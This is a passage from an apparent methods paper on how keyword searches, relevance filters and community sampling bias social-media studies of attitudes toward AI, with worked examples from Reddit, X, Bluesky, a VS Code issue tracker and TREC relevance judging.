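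The same deletion could seriously affect a narrower study. Google's chatbot was called Bard until February 2024, and a study of how students received it would lose up to two thirds of the records that name it. Yüce and colleagues could have run the 728 records through the check that distinguished law degrees from language models, which would have increased the amount the model had to read by less than half a percent. They did keep "perplexity" on the list, but they did not run the check on the 542 records that matched only that word.

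Deleting a common search term can exclude most of the relevant posts. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (Zhu, 2026) studied posts on r/teenagers, starting with a strict list of terms that left out "AI" as a standalone word. The list found only 33 of the 152 relevant posts in the sample, with no false positives. Adding "AI" and several product names raised the total to 130, with 12 false positives. The word "AI" matched nine of those 12, but it also matched 69 relevant posts. Without it, the expanded list would have had almost no false positives but would have missed most of the relevant posts.

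### Passing mentions

Some passing mentions are easy to rule out. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) looks for news about harm from AI. One article it rejected mentions AI only as background to Microsoft's earlier purchase of the company Nuance. Another is about government threats against universities and mentions AI only because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology refers to the "beneficial use" of AI. Both contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and the second also has a word for danger, but neither is about the dangers of AI.

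A post from r/teenagers titled "i just destroyed my phone + why" is harder to classify. The poster describes always being on either TikTok or PolyBuzz, an app for chatting with AI characters. The study counted the post as relevant because Zhu's criterion includes posts in which someone uses AI as well as posts that discuss it. The word-removal test from the education forums, extended to the app's name, would count it as irrelevant, because without the name the post would still be about a broken phone.

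Both decisions are reasonable because the studies have different purposes. The post is good evidence for a study of how far AI has entered teenagers' lives, since its author names a chatbot app alongside TikTok as an ordinary way to spend time. It is close to noise for a study of whether teenagers like AI. A sentiment model would probably score it as negative because of the phone, and the dataset would contain a negative opinion of AI that the post's author never expressed.

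Removing every passing mention can also make opinion look more heated than it is, because people who are angry about AI write whole posts about it, while people who have grown used to it may mention it only when writing about something else. Everyday and social use was the largest theme in Zhu's data, with 4,082 of 11,083 posts, and according to the study these often mention AI incidentally. If a stricter criterion removed half of them, the share of posts about schoolwork would rise from 12.0% to 14.7%, even though teenagers had written no more posts about school.

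The criterion can also classify direct opinions of AI as false positives. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) studies how people talk about using language models for health, and its relevance check cut 62,783 items to 21,773. It gives people abusing ChatGPT to write essays as an example of an unrelated context, but that is a central subject of the education study. The health study's check removed 65% of the matches, compared with 6.5% in the education study. Much of that difference probably comes from how narrowly each study defined its subject.

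## Posts about AI that the search words miss

People often write about AI without using any word that a researcher would put on a search list. They use slang, name a product, post a picture with a short title, or reply to someone who has already named the subject. The search doesn't return these posts, so the dataset leaves out the opinions in them.

### Slang, pictures and replies

"Slop" is now a common word for low-quality AI-generated content. Li and Banks (2026) report in *Defective, Amplified, Contested* that the Cambridge Dictionary added this meaning in June 2025, but that users of the forum 4chan had applied it to lazily made films since the 2010s. A search for "slop" therefore returns complaints about human work, while a search for "AI slop" misses comments like "more slop" under an AI video. Li and Banks searched Reddit for the full phrase and its spelling variants. They found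 no results on r/TikTok and left that forum out, although TikTok is one of the places where people see most of this content. Fans and critics of AI videos also have their own names for recurring characters, such as "strawberry diaper cat", which few researchers would think to search for.

Many posts have hardly any text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* collected 166,045 posts from 21 Reddit communities that support, oppose or debate AI, and 81,774 of them (49%) had no text below the title, typically because the post was a picture, video or link. In four general AI forums, the figure was 31%. The researchers rejected one satirical forum, where people ask whether things are AI-generated, because 18 of the 20 posts they sampled had only a title and they couldn't tell from the titles what the posters thought.

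Replies often leave out the subject because the post above has already named it. In the education forums studied by Yüce and colleagues, 2.1% of posts matched the search for AI terms, compared with 1.1% of comments. Comments tend to be shorter, which probably explains part of the gap. But a reader can tell that a reply such as "mine got flagged too" is about an AI detector only after reading the post it answers. Sometimes only a commenter uses the search phrase, so Li and Banks scanned the comments under posts as well.

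### Product names without "AI"

Product names are the easiest of these gaps to close, because researchers can list them. In the education forums, a search for "AI" alone would have missed the 62,468 records (23.1%) that only named a tool. By the bias formula, the error depends on how much the missed opinions differ from the captured ones. Suppose 40% of the records containing "AI" were negative but only 20% of those that only named a tool, perhaps because people who name a tool are often describing a task they did with it. A search for "AI" alone would then overstate the negative share by 0.23 × 20, or about 5 percentage points. Searching only for tool names, as Murayama and colleagues did on Twitter, would have missed the 65.1% of records that said "AI" and named no tool.

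The 23.1% figure has some problems. Turnitin and Grammarly make up about 22% of the tool mentions in Yüce and colleagues' count, and some of those records concern ordinary plagiarism or spelling checks. The counts for individual tools also add up to only 39,202 mentions, although the same paper reports 94,540 records that name at least one tool. The larger number is probably right, because the relevance check covered 186,305 records, which implies that 9,916 of them matched only "LLM", yet the counts for individual tools include just 2,956 mentions of "LLM".

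Yüce and colleagues chose the tool names by noting which tools came up in records that already contained "AI". This works well for tools that people describe as AI, but it could miss a homework app whose users only ever call it by its name.

### An audit of conflict terms

*Anti-AI in the Wild* dropped its plan to select posts by conflict terms after testing two lists of terms on 382 posts sampled from the 21 communities. The strict list kept only 113 posts (29.6%), and the looser list kept 156 (40.8%). To pass the strict list, a post had to contain a phrase such as "AI bro" or "luddite", or a term for AI together with a contextual word.

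These percentages measure the share of all 382 posts that each rule kept, which may differ from recall because the audit didn't count how many of the posts were relevant. Communities built around AI also contain posts about other things. When a forum's name left its purpose unclear, for example, the researchers accepted it if 11 of 20 sampled posts were for, against or about the debate over AI. If only 55% of the 382 posts were relevant, and these included all 113 that the strict rule kept, the rule's recall would be 54%. If all 382 were relevant, it would be 29.6%. The list did badly in either case, but 29.6% may understate its recall.

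However, the audit probably left out the posts that are hardest to find with keywords. The researchers' sample-size formula gives 382 for the 64,776 posts left after cleaning and 384 for the original 166,045, so they probably sampled from the cleaned posts, all of which had at least five words of text.

That cleaning also undid part of the benefit of collecting whole communities. It removed 101,269 posts, or 61%, mostly because they had no text. The large forum r/antiai kept 48% of its posts, while r/FacebookAIslop, where people share examples of AI images and videos, kept only 16%. The share of posts from anti-AI communities fell from 69% to 64%. A study that drops posts without text therefore measures the opinions of people who write text posts, even if it doesn't use search words.

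Keywords work much better for things with distinctive names. In a second search, the same researchers used 62 patterns to find posts about 46 tools and actions against AI. The patterns found nearly all the posts about tools such as Glaze and Nightshade, which alter a picture so that AI models learn the wrong thing from it. But they found only 9% of the posts about opting out of AI training and 2% of those in a leftover category, where people usually named no tool. The researchers then ran a language model on 2,000 random posts that matched none of the patterns, and it labeled 31 as describing an action. If the model was right about those, the search missed about 14,000 posts in the full collection, compared with the 3,312 that it led to.

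### How differently people choose keywords

King and colleagues, the main source on keyword choice, tested whether people who know a subject well can think of most of its vocabulary. Their experiment with 43 people covered Obamacare and the Boston Marathon bombings. For Obamacare, they told the participants to imagine 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare", written around the time of the US Supreme Court's decision on the law. The participants could look at a sample of the posts and had to list words that would select the posts about Obamacare and leave out the rest. The Boston task worked the same way.

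| | Obamacare | Boston bombings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median number of words per person | 8 | 7 |
| Words named by only one person | 66% | 59% |

The 43 people came up with 149 different words for Obamacare, and no two people gave the same list. King and colleagues explain this with research on memory, which shows that recalling several items from a set makes it harder to recall the others, even though people would recognize them immediately. Someone who has just written "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "chatbot" may therefore struggle to think of "clanker", even if they read it that morning.

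The wide spread in sentiment between the 43 Boston lists shows that the choice of list matters. King and colleagues scored every post with the same fixed dictionary of positive and negative words, so the spread comes only from which posts each list retrieved. Disagreement between the lists wouldn't be enough to show this, because different words can still find the same posts.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for published research, because its participants were students who, unlike many researchers, had no reason to test and revise their lists. But a researcher's first list can be just as incomplete. Zhu's strict list missed most of the relevant posts in the r/teenagers sample, and only testing it against hand-coded posts revealed this.

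### Finding the missing words in the data

Because people recognize words better than they recall them, King and colleagues designed a method in which a computer suggests search words and a person chooses among them. The method starts with a reference set of posts that are certainly about the topic, such as every post containing "ChatGPT", and a search set of other posts that may or may not be about it.

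1. Train several classifiers to tell the reference set from a sample of the search set.
2. Apply them to the whole search set, and pick out the posts that at least one classifier mistakes for reference posts. These are probably about the topic too.
3. List the words that appear in a larger share of those posts than of the rest of the search set. A word in 5 of 10 picked posts and 15 of 50 others goes on the list, because 50% is more than 30%.
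4. Rank the words by how well they separate the two groups, and let the researcher choose. The researcher can then add the chosen words to the search and start again.

The words typical of the remaining posts are also useful, since a researcher can exclude them. King and colleagues tested the method on tweets about the Boston bombings, mixed with tweets that mentioned Boston in the days before the attack. It suggested "prayforboston" and "fbi" as words for the attack. It classed "marathon" as a word for the other tweets, because people had been discussing the race beforehand, although it is one of the first words most people would choose to find tweets about the attack.

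The method could turn up slang for AI that appears in the same kind of post as "ChatGPT". It can't help with a picture that has no text, and it tends to find discussions that resemble the reference set. If the reference posts are mostly students asking about essays, the classifiers may miss an illustrator's complaint about stolen drawings.

Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, searched an archive of 3,530,486 posts from 47 mental health forums for posts about using AI for emotional support. They avoided choosing a reference set by having a language model read 120,000 random posts. They took about 800 AI terms from the posts it marked as relevant and reduced these by hand to 146 keywords. The keywords matched 572,734 posts, or 16% of the archive, which is far too many for all of them to be about AI. The language model then kept only 6,206 of them. Aghakhani and Rezapour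 accepted very low precision at the keyword stage to miss fewer relevant posts, and relied on the model to remove the irrelevant ones.

If search words are drawn from random posts, they don't depend on what a researcher already had in mind. This method is less useful for finding rare words when few posts are relevant. Going by the 6,206 posts finally kept, a random sample of 120,000 would contain about 210 relevant posts. A term that appears in one relevant post in a thousand would have about a one in five chance of appearing in that sample.

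### Search words that contain an opinion

Some search terms mostly find posts by people with a particular opinion. People who like an AI video rarely use the phrase "AI slop", except to object to it. Suppose 300 of a forum's 1,000 posts about AI videos are critical. If half the critical posts and 5% of the others use the phrase, a search for it finds 150 critical posts and 35 others. The resulting dataset would be 81% critical, compared with 30% of all the forum's posts about AI videos.

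Li and Banks built their dataset of 516 posts and comments this way, which makes sense because they wanted to know what people who use the term "AI slop" mean by it. They still found users who enjoyed the videos and users who argued that good AI content isn't slop. But their dataset could not show how many people dislike AI videos.

Search terms can favor negative posts even when they aren't insults. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* searched for "ChatGPT" and "GPT", phrases such as "AI cheating", "AI detector" and "AI homework", and school words such as "essay" and "class". A teacher's post complaining about AI cheating matches several of these terms, while a post praising a lesson plan made with Google's Gemini may match none. Posts about cheating therefore probably make up a larger share of the dataset than of the forums' discussions of AI.

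If a search uses slogans from both sides, the share of critics in the dataset depends on how many people on each side use their own side's slogans, which researchers seldom know. Neutral terms that both sides need, such as the name of a video tool, are safer, though they bring in more irrelevant posts.

### A study of AI layoffs on X

*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) uses loaded phrases to define the two sides of a debate and compares how much attention each side gets. The "capital" side stresses productivity and opportunity, while the "labour" side stresses job losses. Bose searched X for phrases such as "AI will create jobs" for the capital side and "AI took my job" for the labour side. Each post's reach score was its likes, plus twice its retweets, plus 1.5 times its quotes. Bose then repeated the comparison with posts from 20 chosen accounts, and again with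 posts from ten Reddit forums, five for each side, using votes, comments and cross-posts for the Reddit score.

| Source of posts | Posts | Mean reach, capital ÷ labour | p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X, chosen phrases | 392 | 1.09 | 0.891 |
| X, chosen accounts | 96 | 3.12 | 0.000003 |
| Reddit, chosen forums | 647 | 0.98 | 0.997 |

The phrases showed no clear difference in reach, and the median post on the labour side scored higher, at 3.00 against 1.75. Bose concluded that keyword search was too noisy for the question because it returned spam, irony and news alongside real opinions. That could be true, since irrelevant posts make two groups look more alike, and a post mocking the phrase "AI will create jobs" would count towards the capital side. But Bose's quality check covered posts from the chosen accounts, so it didn't measure how noisy the phrase search was. The account method also relied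 on keywords, keeping only posts with words about AI or layoffs, and some of these were false matches, such as "modelling" for "model".

The bigger change between the two designs was whose posts they compared. The phrase search could return anyone's posts, whereas the chosen accounts belonged to chief executives, investors and AI researchers on the capital side and mainly to journalists and critics on the labour side. Mean reach rose from 60 to 5,184 for capital and from 55 to 1,660 for labour.

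The account comparison effectively covers only three people. Several of the 20 accounts returned no posts. Bose reports that the labour posts came from accounts with a mean of 725,000 followers. Because that is exactly the follower count of the largest labour account, which belongs to the technology journalist Trung Phan, every labour post must have come from him. The capital mean of 6,747,541 is exactly what 49 posts by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and 12 by OpenAI's, Sam Altman, would give. The ratio of 3.12 therefore compares two of the best-known executives in the industry with one journalist. The tiny p-value was calculated as if the 96 posts were independent evidence about two camps, but they appear to come from only these three people.

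Bose tried to correct for audience size by dividing each score by the logarithm of the account's followers, which lowered the ratio to 2.69. This correction could hardly have changed the result, because the logarithm turns a ninefold difference in followers into a difference of about 17%. A regression that controlled for followers gave p = 0.056 for the difference between the camps. Trung Phan's was the only labour account, so no calculation can separate the effect of the camp from the effect of the account.

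The Reddit result also fits the explanation that the difference comes from who was sampled, since ordinary users showed no gap on X or Reddit and the gap appeared only when Bose looked at executives. But Reddit may spread posts differently, as Bose suggests, and the Reddit data had its own keyword filter, so noise is possible there too. The two results on X may not conflict, because a true ratio of about 1.6 would fit both 95% confidence intervals (0.62 to 1.82 for the phrases and 1.39 to 11.49 for the accounts).

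A fairer test of the noise explanation would be to read a sample of the posts that the phrases found, remove the irrelevant ones and see whether a gap appears. The study is good evidence that the way posts are collected can change the answer, but weak evidence that keyword search was the method that got it wrong.

### Whole communities

Collecting every post in a community recovers slang, replies and references that make sense only in that forum. But researchers must then choose which communities to include, and they often find them through keyword searches. *Anti-AI in the Wild* looked for communities by running 17 Reddit searches, such as "clanker", "AI art theft", "ban AI" and "poison AI", and by following links between forums. Most of these searches use critics' vocabulary. The final selection had 15 anti-AI communities, four pro-AI ones and two mixed ones, an imbalance that may partly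 reflect the search terms.

The choice of communities can matter more than any filter. In communities devoted to the conflict over AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic (rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away), compared with 4.4% in general AI forums. Pooling the two would give 9.4%, because the general forums supplied about four times as many posts. A researcher who picked other forums, or more of one kind, could get nearly any figure between 4.4% and 30.0%. The study avoids this problem by reporting the two kinds of community separately.

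Large forums dominate a pooled result. In *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education*, r/teachers supplied 2,769 of the 3,789 posts (73%), while two student communities supplied 204 (5%). The study attributes this to the size of the forums, not to sampling bias. That is reasonable for a study that compares groups, but a single percentage for "opinion on AI in schools" would mostly describe teachers.

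Moderators also affect who can post. In 2023 the moderators of one anti-AI forum announced that they were banning pro-AI users by hand while the bots that usually did so were offline. A dataset could contain every post from such a forum, all of them relevant, and still leave out the people moderators banned for disagreeing.

### Chosen accounts and starter packs

A list of accounts lets a researcher follow people whatever words they use and see which of them stay silent, but someone has to choose the accounts. Bose picked well-known people by hand, based on their public positions on AI and work, so the dataset couldn't show what ordinary workers say. Of the 96 posts, 19 were retweets, which may reveal little about what the account's owner thinks.

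Huynh and colleagues relied largely on users of the social network Bluesky to select accounts. Bluesky users make "starter packs", which are lists of accounts for others to follow, usually around a theme. The researchers searched for posts that mentioned starter packs along with words such as "AI" or "LLM", then used a classifier and their own reading to keep the relevant packs. They sorted the AI packs by hand, partly because some groups of artists oppose AI without saying so in the description, and a keyword search of the descriptions would have missed them.

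This produced six groups, including 2,398 artists who reject AI, 277 artists who use it, 588 anti-AI activists and 349 pro-AI activists. Overlap was modest, and 84–90% of the members of each activist group were in no other group. The group sizes depend on which lists Bluesky users had made and advertised, so they don't show that artists who reject AI outnumber those who use it by nine to one. People who weren't on any list are missing.

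Starter packs are more useful for measuring how a known group reacts to an event. Because the researchers had each member's posts from January 2025 to August 2026, they could count the members who ignored the release of the DeepSeek model as well as those who discussed it. But they still identified the discussion by keyword, so a member who wrote only about "that new Chinese model" would count as having ignored it.

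## Filters whose accuracy changes over time or differs between groups

Studies of attitudes toward AI often report a change or a comparison, such as a rise in criticism since 2023 or a gap between teachers and students. These results can be correct even if the filter is biased, because equal errors cancel out in the subtraction. If a filter understates the share of negative opinion by 14 points in both 2024 and 2026, a true rise from 40% to 45% appears as a rise from 26% to 31%, which is still 5 points.

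Comparisons over time or between groups are accurate only if the filter's bias stays the same, and constant precision and recall don't guarantee that. Complaints about computer opponents in video games don't become more negative when people turn against AI, so false positives like these shrink a change over time just as they shrink a gap between groups. If a fifth of the kept posts are false positives every year, and the filter misses relevant posts at random, a true rise of 10 points in the share of negative posts appears as only 8. A filter with constant accuracy like this one doesn't create a trend when opinion hasn't moved, but a filter whose accuracy changes can. Few researchers check for this. TeBlunthuis (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, reviewed communication research that used automated classifiers and found that scholars largely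 ignore the bias that classification errors cause, although even highly accurate classifiers produce it.

### Counting posts

Researchers often use the number of posts per year to measure how much people talk about AI. The definitions of recall (R) and precision (P) give:

kept posts = relevant posts × R / P

If R / P stays the same, every yearly count may be wrong but the growth rate is right. Suppose people write 10,000 relevant posts every year and precision is always 80%, but recall rises from 60% to 90%, perhaps because more people start naming ChatGPT, which is on the search list. The filter keeps 7,500 posts in the first year and 11,250 in the last, an apparent growth of 50% when the number of relevant posts hasn't changed. Falling precision also inflates growth. If recall had stayed at 60% while precision fell from 80% to 60%, the count would have risen from 7,500 to 10,000.

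### When AI becomes a common subject

Precision also rises with prevalence, even if the filter and people's vocabulary stay the same:

P = prevalence × R / (prevalence × R + (1 − prevalence) × F)

Here F is the share of irrelevant posts that the filter lets in. Medical statisticians use the same formula to judge how reliable a positive test for a rare disease is, and *Classifier comparison using precision* (2016) recommends it for comparing classifiers. The table shows its results for two archives of a million posts each. In both, recall is 80%, F is 0.2%, and 30% of the relevant posts that the filter keeps are negative, compared with 10% of the irrelevant posts it keeps.

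| | Early archive | Later archive |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prevalence | 0.2% | 2% |
| Relevant posts | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Relevant posts kept | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Irrelevant posts kept | 1,996 | 1,960 |
| Precision | 44% | 89% |
| Reported negative share | 19% | 28% |

The study reports a 9-point rise in negativity, although opinion is the same in both archives. Irrelevant posts lowered measured negativity in the earlier archive, but the later one had too few of them, relative to posts about AI, to do the same. The study also understates the growth in posts about AI, which increased tenfold while the number of posts the filter kept increased only fivefold, from 3,596 to 17,960.

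The prevalence of relevant posts has been rising. On r/teenagers, the share of posts that matched Zhu's keyword list rose from 0.43% in 2023–2025 to 1.08% in the first seven months of 2026. The list was checked on one month of posts and applied to all 43 months.

Correcting the counts for precision helps only if the precision figure is current. A researcher who measured 44% precision in the early archive and applied it to the later one would estimate about 10,000 relevant posts there, half the real number. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) explains that the right adjustment depends on which property of the classifier is stable. The classifier may treat relevant texts the same way in every period, and irrelevant texts likewise, in which case precision changes with prevalence, as in the table. Alternatively, a text with a given classifier score may always have the same chance of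 being relevant.

Wu and Resnick simulated what happens when a researcher picks the wrong one of the two assumptions. In one simulation, the true share of the texts of interest rose from 20% to 60%. Under the wrong assumption, the estimated new share was 53% with a strong classifier and 24% with a weak one, which missed almost the whole rise. In another, the true share rose only from 31% to 33%, but the opposite mistake with a weak classifier gave an estimate of 98%.

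For posts about AI, the first possibility seems more natural, because people usually decide to write about AI and then choose their words. Similarly, in Wu and Resnick's example, a buyer likes or dislikes a product before writing the review. But the first possibility holds only while people keep choosing the same words.

### AI in the Visual Studio Code issue tracker

*How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a filter can change the trends in a dataset. The study analyzed the public issue tracker of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, from January 2021 to early June 2026. An issue is a bug report or request with its comments. The study kept the 43,806 issues that had at least one of 12 search terms, such as "Copilot", "Claude" and "LLM", in the title, text or comments. One of the terms was "cursor", which is the name of an AI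 code editor but also the word for the on-screen pointer.

Rumriankit and colleagues labeled 300 of these issues by hand and found that 44.7% mentioned an AI term only incidentally. Many were ordinary editor bugs that contained the word "copilot", so a rule based on the distance between words could not get precision above 0.60. They then trained a classifier on the 300 labeled issues. In cross-validation, which tests a classifier on examples held back from training, it had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.84. It kept 25,227 issues, or 57.6% of those left after very short issues had been removed.

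The filter changed what programmers seemed to be concerned about. The table's last column gives the number of labeled issues the classifier kept, calculated from the published percentages.

| Main concern | Before filtering | After filtering | Issues kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bug fixing | 31.7% | 49.1% | 83 of 95 |
| Productivity | 12.0% | 20.7% | 35 of 36 |
| Security | 5.3% | 8.9% | 15 of 16 |
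| Testing | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5 of 6 |
| Hallucination | 1.3% | 2.4% | 4 of 4 |
| Code generation | 2.0% | 1.2% | 2 of 6 |
| Documentation | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2 of 2 |
| Licensing | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1 of 1 |
| Other (AI only incidental) | 44.7% | 13.0% | 22 of 134 |

Most of this shift comes from removing the incidental issues, which left a larger share for everything else. Among the issues that were about AI, bug fixing made up 57% before filtering and 56% after. Code generation is the exception, because the classifier dropped four of the six issues about it. Six issues are too few to prove anything, but the classifier may work worst on the activity that AI coding tools are best known for, which is worrying. The 13.0% is probably too low, since a precision of 0.79 implies that about 21% of the kept issues were incidental. The 13.0% seems to come from the same 300 issues that the classifier learned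 from.

Rumriankit and colleagues fitted their main topic model to the unfiltered issues so that the classifier couldn't remove a theme before they saw it. They then calculated each topic's monthly share of the issues and tested it for a trend with the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of months and counts how often the later one is higher. Of the 122 topics with enough data, 84 rose and 17 fell. The topic about the mouse cursor and pointer fell fastest, by about 0.16 percentage points a month, followed by autocomplete suggestions, the terminal, Jupyter notebooks and keyboard shortcuts.

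Four of these five topics have nothing to do with AI. Their shares fell because the number of matching issues grew so fast, from 3,168 in 2024 to 20,278 in 2025, when Microsoft was building AI agents into the editor. When Rumriankit and colleagues fitted a new model to the filtered issues, 78 of its 86 topics rose and none fell. They concluded that discussion of how to run AI tools had really grown and that the declines were artifacts of the changing mix of issues.

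Rumriankit and colleagues can't tell from the refit whether people stopped writing about autocomplete, the one AI topic among the five. The new model sorted the issues into different topics, and they had not saved which issue went into which topic, so they couldn't look for a counterpart. They acknowledge this and treat the decline as another artifact. It could also be real, since autocomplete was Copilot's main function in 2021 and chat and agents came later.

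The classifier may even have hidden such a decline. About 80% of the keyword matches date from 2025 and 2026. If the 300 labeled issues were drawn at random, only about 19 came from 2021 and 2022, so the classifier learned mostly from recent issues. If it missed a larger share of the early issues about AI, many of which concerned autocomplete, the topic would look smaller in those years than it was. Precision and recall for each year would show whether this happened, but the published figures combine all the years.

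The 78 rising topics are also weaker evidence than they look. Monthly shares add up to 100%, so it is odd that nearly all of them grew and none shrank. Rumriankit and colleagues point out that the test counts a topic that goes from nothing to something as rising. The test can also do this for a topic whose true share never changes. Suppose a topic always makes up 1% of issues about AI. In an early month with 20 such issues, its measured share will be zero about four times out of five. In a later month with 1,000, it will have about ten issues, a share close to 1%. Most comparisons between an early month and a late one will therefore show an increase. The early months had few issues, since even the unfiltered search found only about 98 a month in 2021.

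The sixfold growth in 2025 is uncertain for a similar reason, because it measures growth in keyword matches. If the search's precision doubled that year while its recall stayed the same, the number of issues about AI grew almost thirteenfold. If precision halved, the number grew about threefold. Precision could have risen because more issues were about AI, or fallen because more people had Copilot installed and mentioned it in passing. The fastest-rising topic on Rumriankit and colleagues' list was about running Linux inside Windows, which they classed as an ordinary editor problem.

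### Vocabulary that ages

A search word can acquire a meaning related to AI during the period a study covers, as "cursor" and "slop" did. Li and Banks trace "slop" back to about 1400 and write that people began applying it to AI images after the release of generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. Merriam-Webster named it word of the year in 2025. In a search for "slop" across the past ten years, most of the early matches would be complaints about films and other human work, and far more of the later ones would be about AI, so the search's precision would rise. A researcher who treated every match as a post about AI would date the backlash against AI too early and underestimate how fast it grew.

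New words have the opposite effect on a fixed list, because they lower its recall. *Anti-AI in the Wild* lists several recent insults, including "AI bros" for people who promote AI and "cogsucker" for people attached to chatbots. Suppose people write 1,000 posts about AI every year, 400 of them negative, and a list from 2023 at first finds 80% of both the negative posts and the others. A study using the list correctly reports that 40% are negative. Two years later, many critics use words that aren't on the list, so it finds only half of the negative posts but still 80% of the others. The study then reports 200 negative posts out of 680, or 29%, although the true share is still 40%. Classifiers have the same weakness. Wu and Resnick note that terms that appear after a classifier's training cause more frequent errors.

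Changing the search terms during a study also means that data from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, collected posts from X about OpenAI's image generator 4o Image Gen. For the first two weeks after its release, they searched every day for broad terms such as "openai", "chatgpt" and "4o", which often returned relevant posts. Later these terms returned more and more unrelated posts, as a smaller share of the talk about OpenAI concerned images, so Ge and colleagues switched to weekly searches for narrower terms, such as "create image", "gpt image" and "prompt share".

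The two lists suited Ge and colleagues, who wanted example prompts for testing image models. They collected 68,000 posts, and a language model rated 47% of them as very likely or certainly relevant. But a count of posts over time would probably drop at the two-week mark even if interest stayed the same, because the search became narrower then.

Researchers who have a complete archive can avoid such a break by applying their latest keyword list to every year. The list will still fit some years better than others, because a list compiled in 2026 contains the words people use that year.

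Collecting whole communities doesn't remove the problem, because communities also appear and disappear. The largest anti-AI forum in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, r/antiai, had its first post in March 2025. In the next 15 months it received 47,035 posts, 28% of all the posts the study collected from communities polarized over AI. A graph of opinion across all these communities would change in 2025 partly because a large new forum had joined the sample.

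### Filters that favor one group

The arithmetic for two years also applies to two groups. If the two columns in the table of archives represented a forum that rarely discusses AI and one that often does, the same filter would make the first seem less critical of AI. Yüce and colleagues' removal rates in the education forums ranged from 2.7% on r/Professors to 28.0% on r/LawSchool, so differences between real groups can be large.

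*Inflating Topic Relevance with Ideology* (Guo, Hwa and colleagues, 2020) measured how far search words favor one side of a debate, using more than 7 million tweets from around the 2016 US presidential election. The tweets came from people who followed either Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump but not both. Experts supplied 29 keywords for immigration and 34 for gun control, and about three quarters of these were significantly more common on one side. Some were slogans, such as "#NoBanNoWall", but plain names for the subject were skewed too. Trump's followers used "gun control" and "immigration" more, while Clinton's used "gun violence" and "refugee" more. A search for "gun control" would therefore have over-represented Trump's followers.

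Guo and colleagues then trained three relevance classifiers on tweets selected with one side's keywords. For gun control, when the keywords leaned toward Clinton's followers, the odds that a tweet came from one of them were about eight times as high in the training set as in the rest of the data. The classifiers also learned signs of the subject other than the keywords, which reduced the imbalance in the tweets they selected to about 2.3 to 2.6 times. Some of the remaining imbalance may be real, because nobody knows how often each side tweeted about guns.

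The difference in precision between the two sides is clearer evidence of unequal treatment. Of the tweets one classifier selected, 81% of those from Clinton's followers were relevant but only 59% of those from Trump's, according to crowd workers who judged a sample of 100. Suppose half of each side's relevant tweets were negative, along with 10% of the irrelevant ones. The study would then report 42% negative for Clinton's followers and 34% for Trump's, a gap of 8 or 9 points, even though the two groups held the same opinion.

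A broad keyword list reduces the problem. *Sampled Datasets Risk Substantial Bias in the Identification of Political Polarization* used every Polish political retweet from one 24-hour period as a benchmark. A list covering both main parties, prominent politicians and current hashtags produced nearly the same spread of political positions as the full data. When the researchers split the list into words typical of the left and words typical of the right, each half gave heavily skewed results, because the two camps used largely different words. Even the full list kept only about half of the retweets of politicians, and positions estimated from those alone understated one camp.

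Both of these studies concern party politics, and people may not divide over AI along the same lines. But filtering rules that don't mention opinion can also remove a larger share of posts from one side of the AI debate than from the other. The cleaning step in *Anti-AI in the Wild* kept 41% of the posts from pro-AI forums and 36% from anti-AI forums.

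## Disagreement over what counts as being about AI

Precision and recall compare a filter's decisions with a person's judgment of which posts are relevant. Careful people disagree about relevance, so the same filter can score well against one coder and badly against another. Including or excluding the posts they disagree about can also change the opinion that a study reports.

Yüce and colleagues had two coders read 583 of the Reddit records that matched their search terms. The coders marked a record as irrelevant if it did not engage substantively with generative AI in education. The more lenient coder rejected 10% of the records and the stricter one rejected 26%, and the kappa for their agreement was 0.42. The keyword search's precision in this sample was therefore 90% by the lenient coder's judgment and 74% by the stricter coder's.

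Neither figure applies to the whole dataset, because the sample over-represents small topics. It had to include at least three posts from each of the 18 topics in each of eight half-years, which could account for 432 of the 583 posts. The policy and law topic, where the relevance model removed half the records, would supply at least 24 posts, or 4% of the sample, although it held only 0.7% of all records.

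Both coders rejected the same 9% of the records. The strict coder rejected another 17% that the lenient one kept, while the lenient coder rejected only 1% that the strict one kept. Careless mistakes would probably have been split more evenly, so the coders more likely had different standards for what counts as being about AI. People can reasonably disagree on whether one sentence about ChatGPT in a long post is a substantive engagement with AI.

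Suppose that half of the posts both coders kept are negative, and 20% of the disputed posts are. A study that follows the strict coder would report that 50% of posts are negative. A study that follows the lenient coder would also include the disputed posts, which make up 17 of every 90 it keeps, and would report 44%. At the extreme, if every disputed post were negative and none of the others were, the two results would be 19 points apart. These gaps would remain even if each study's filter matched its coder's decisions perfectly.

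### Assessors at TREC

Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied this problem for decades, mainly at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. The organizers give every team the same documents and the same topics, which are written descriptions of what somebody wants to find. Each team's system returns a ranked list of documents for every topic. Assessors judge which of the highest-ranked documents are relevant, and the organizers score the systems against those judgments. In NIST's outline of the method, the assessors also write the topics.

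By convention, one assessor's judgments are the official ones for each topic. Harter (1996), in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, called for rigorous tests of when differences between assessors affect measured performance. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, ranked the same systems using different sets of judgments. The judgments differed substantially, but the rankings were very highly correlated.

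A more recent experiment shows how much two assessors can disagree. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2023) evaluated systems that search Chinese, Persian and Russian news using English queries. For 28 combinations of topic and language, a second assessor judged the same documents under the same instructions. The counts in this table are sums of the published cross-tabulations of the two assessors' labels. Overlap is the number of documents that both assessors called relevant, divided by the number that at least one called relevant.

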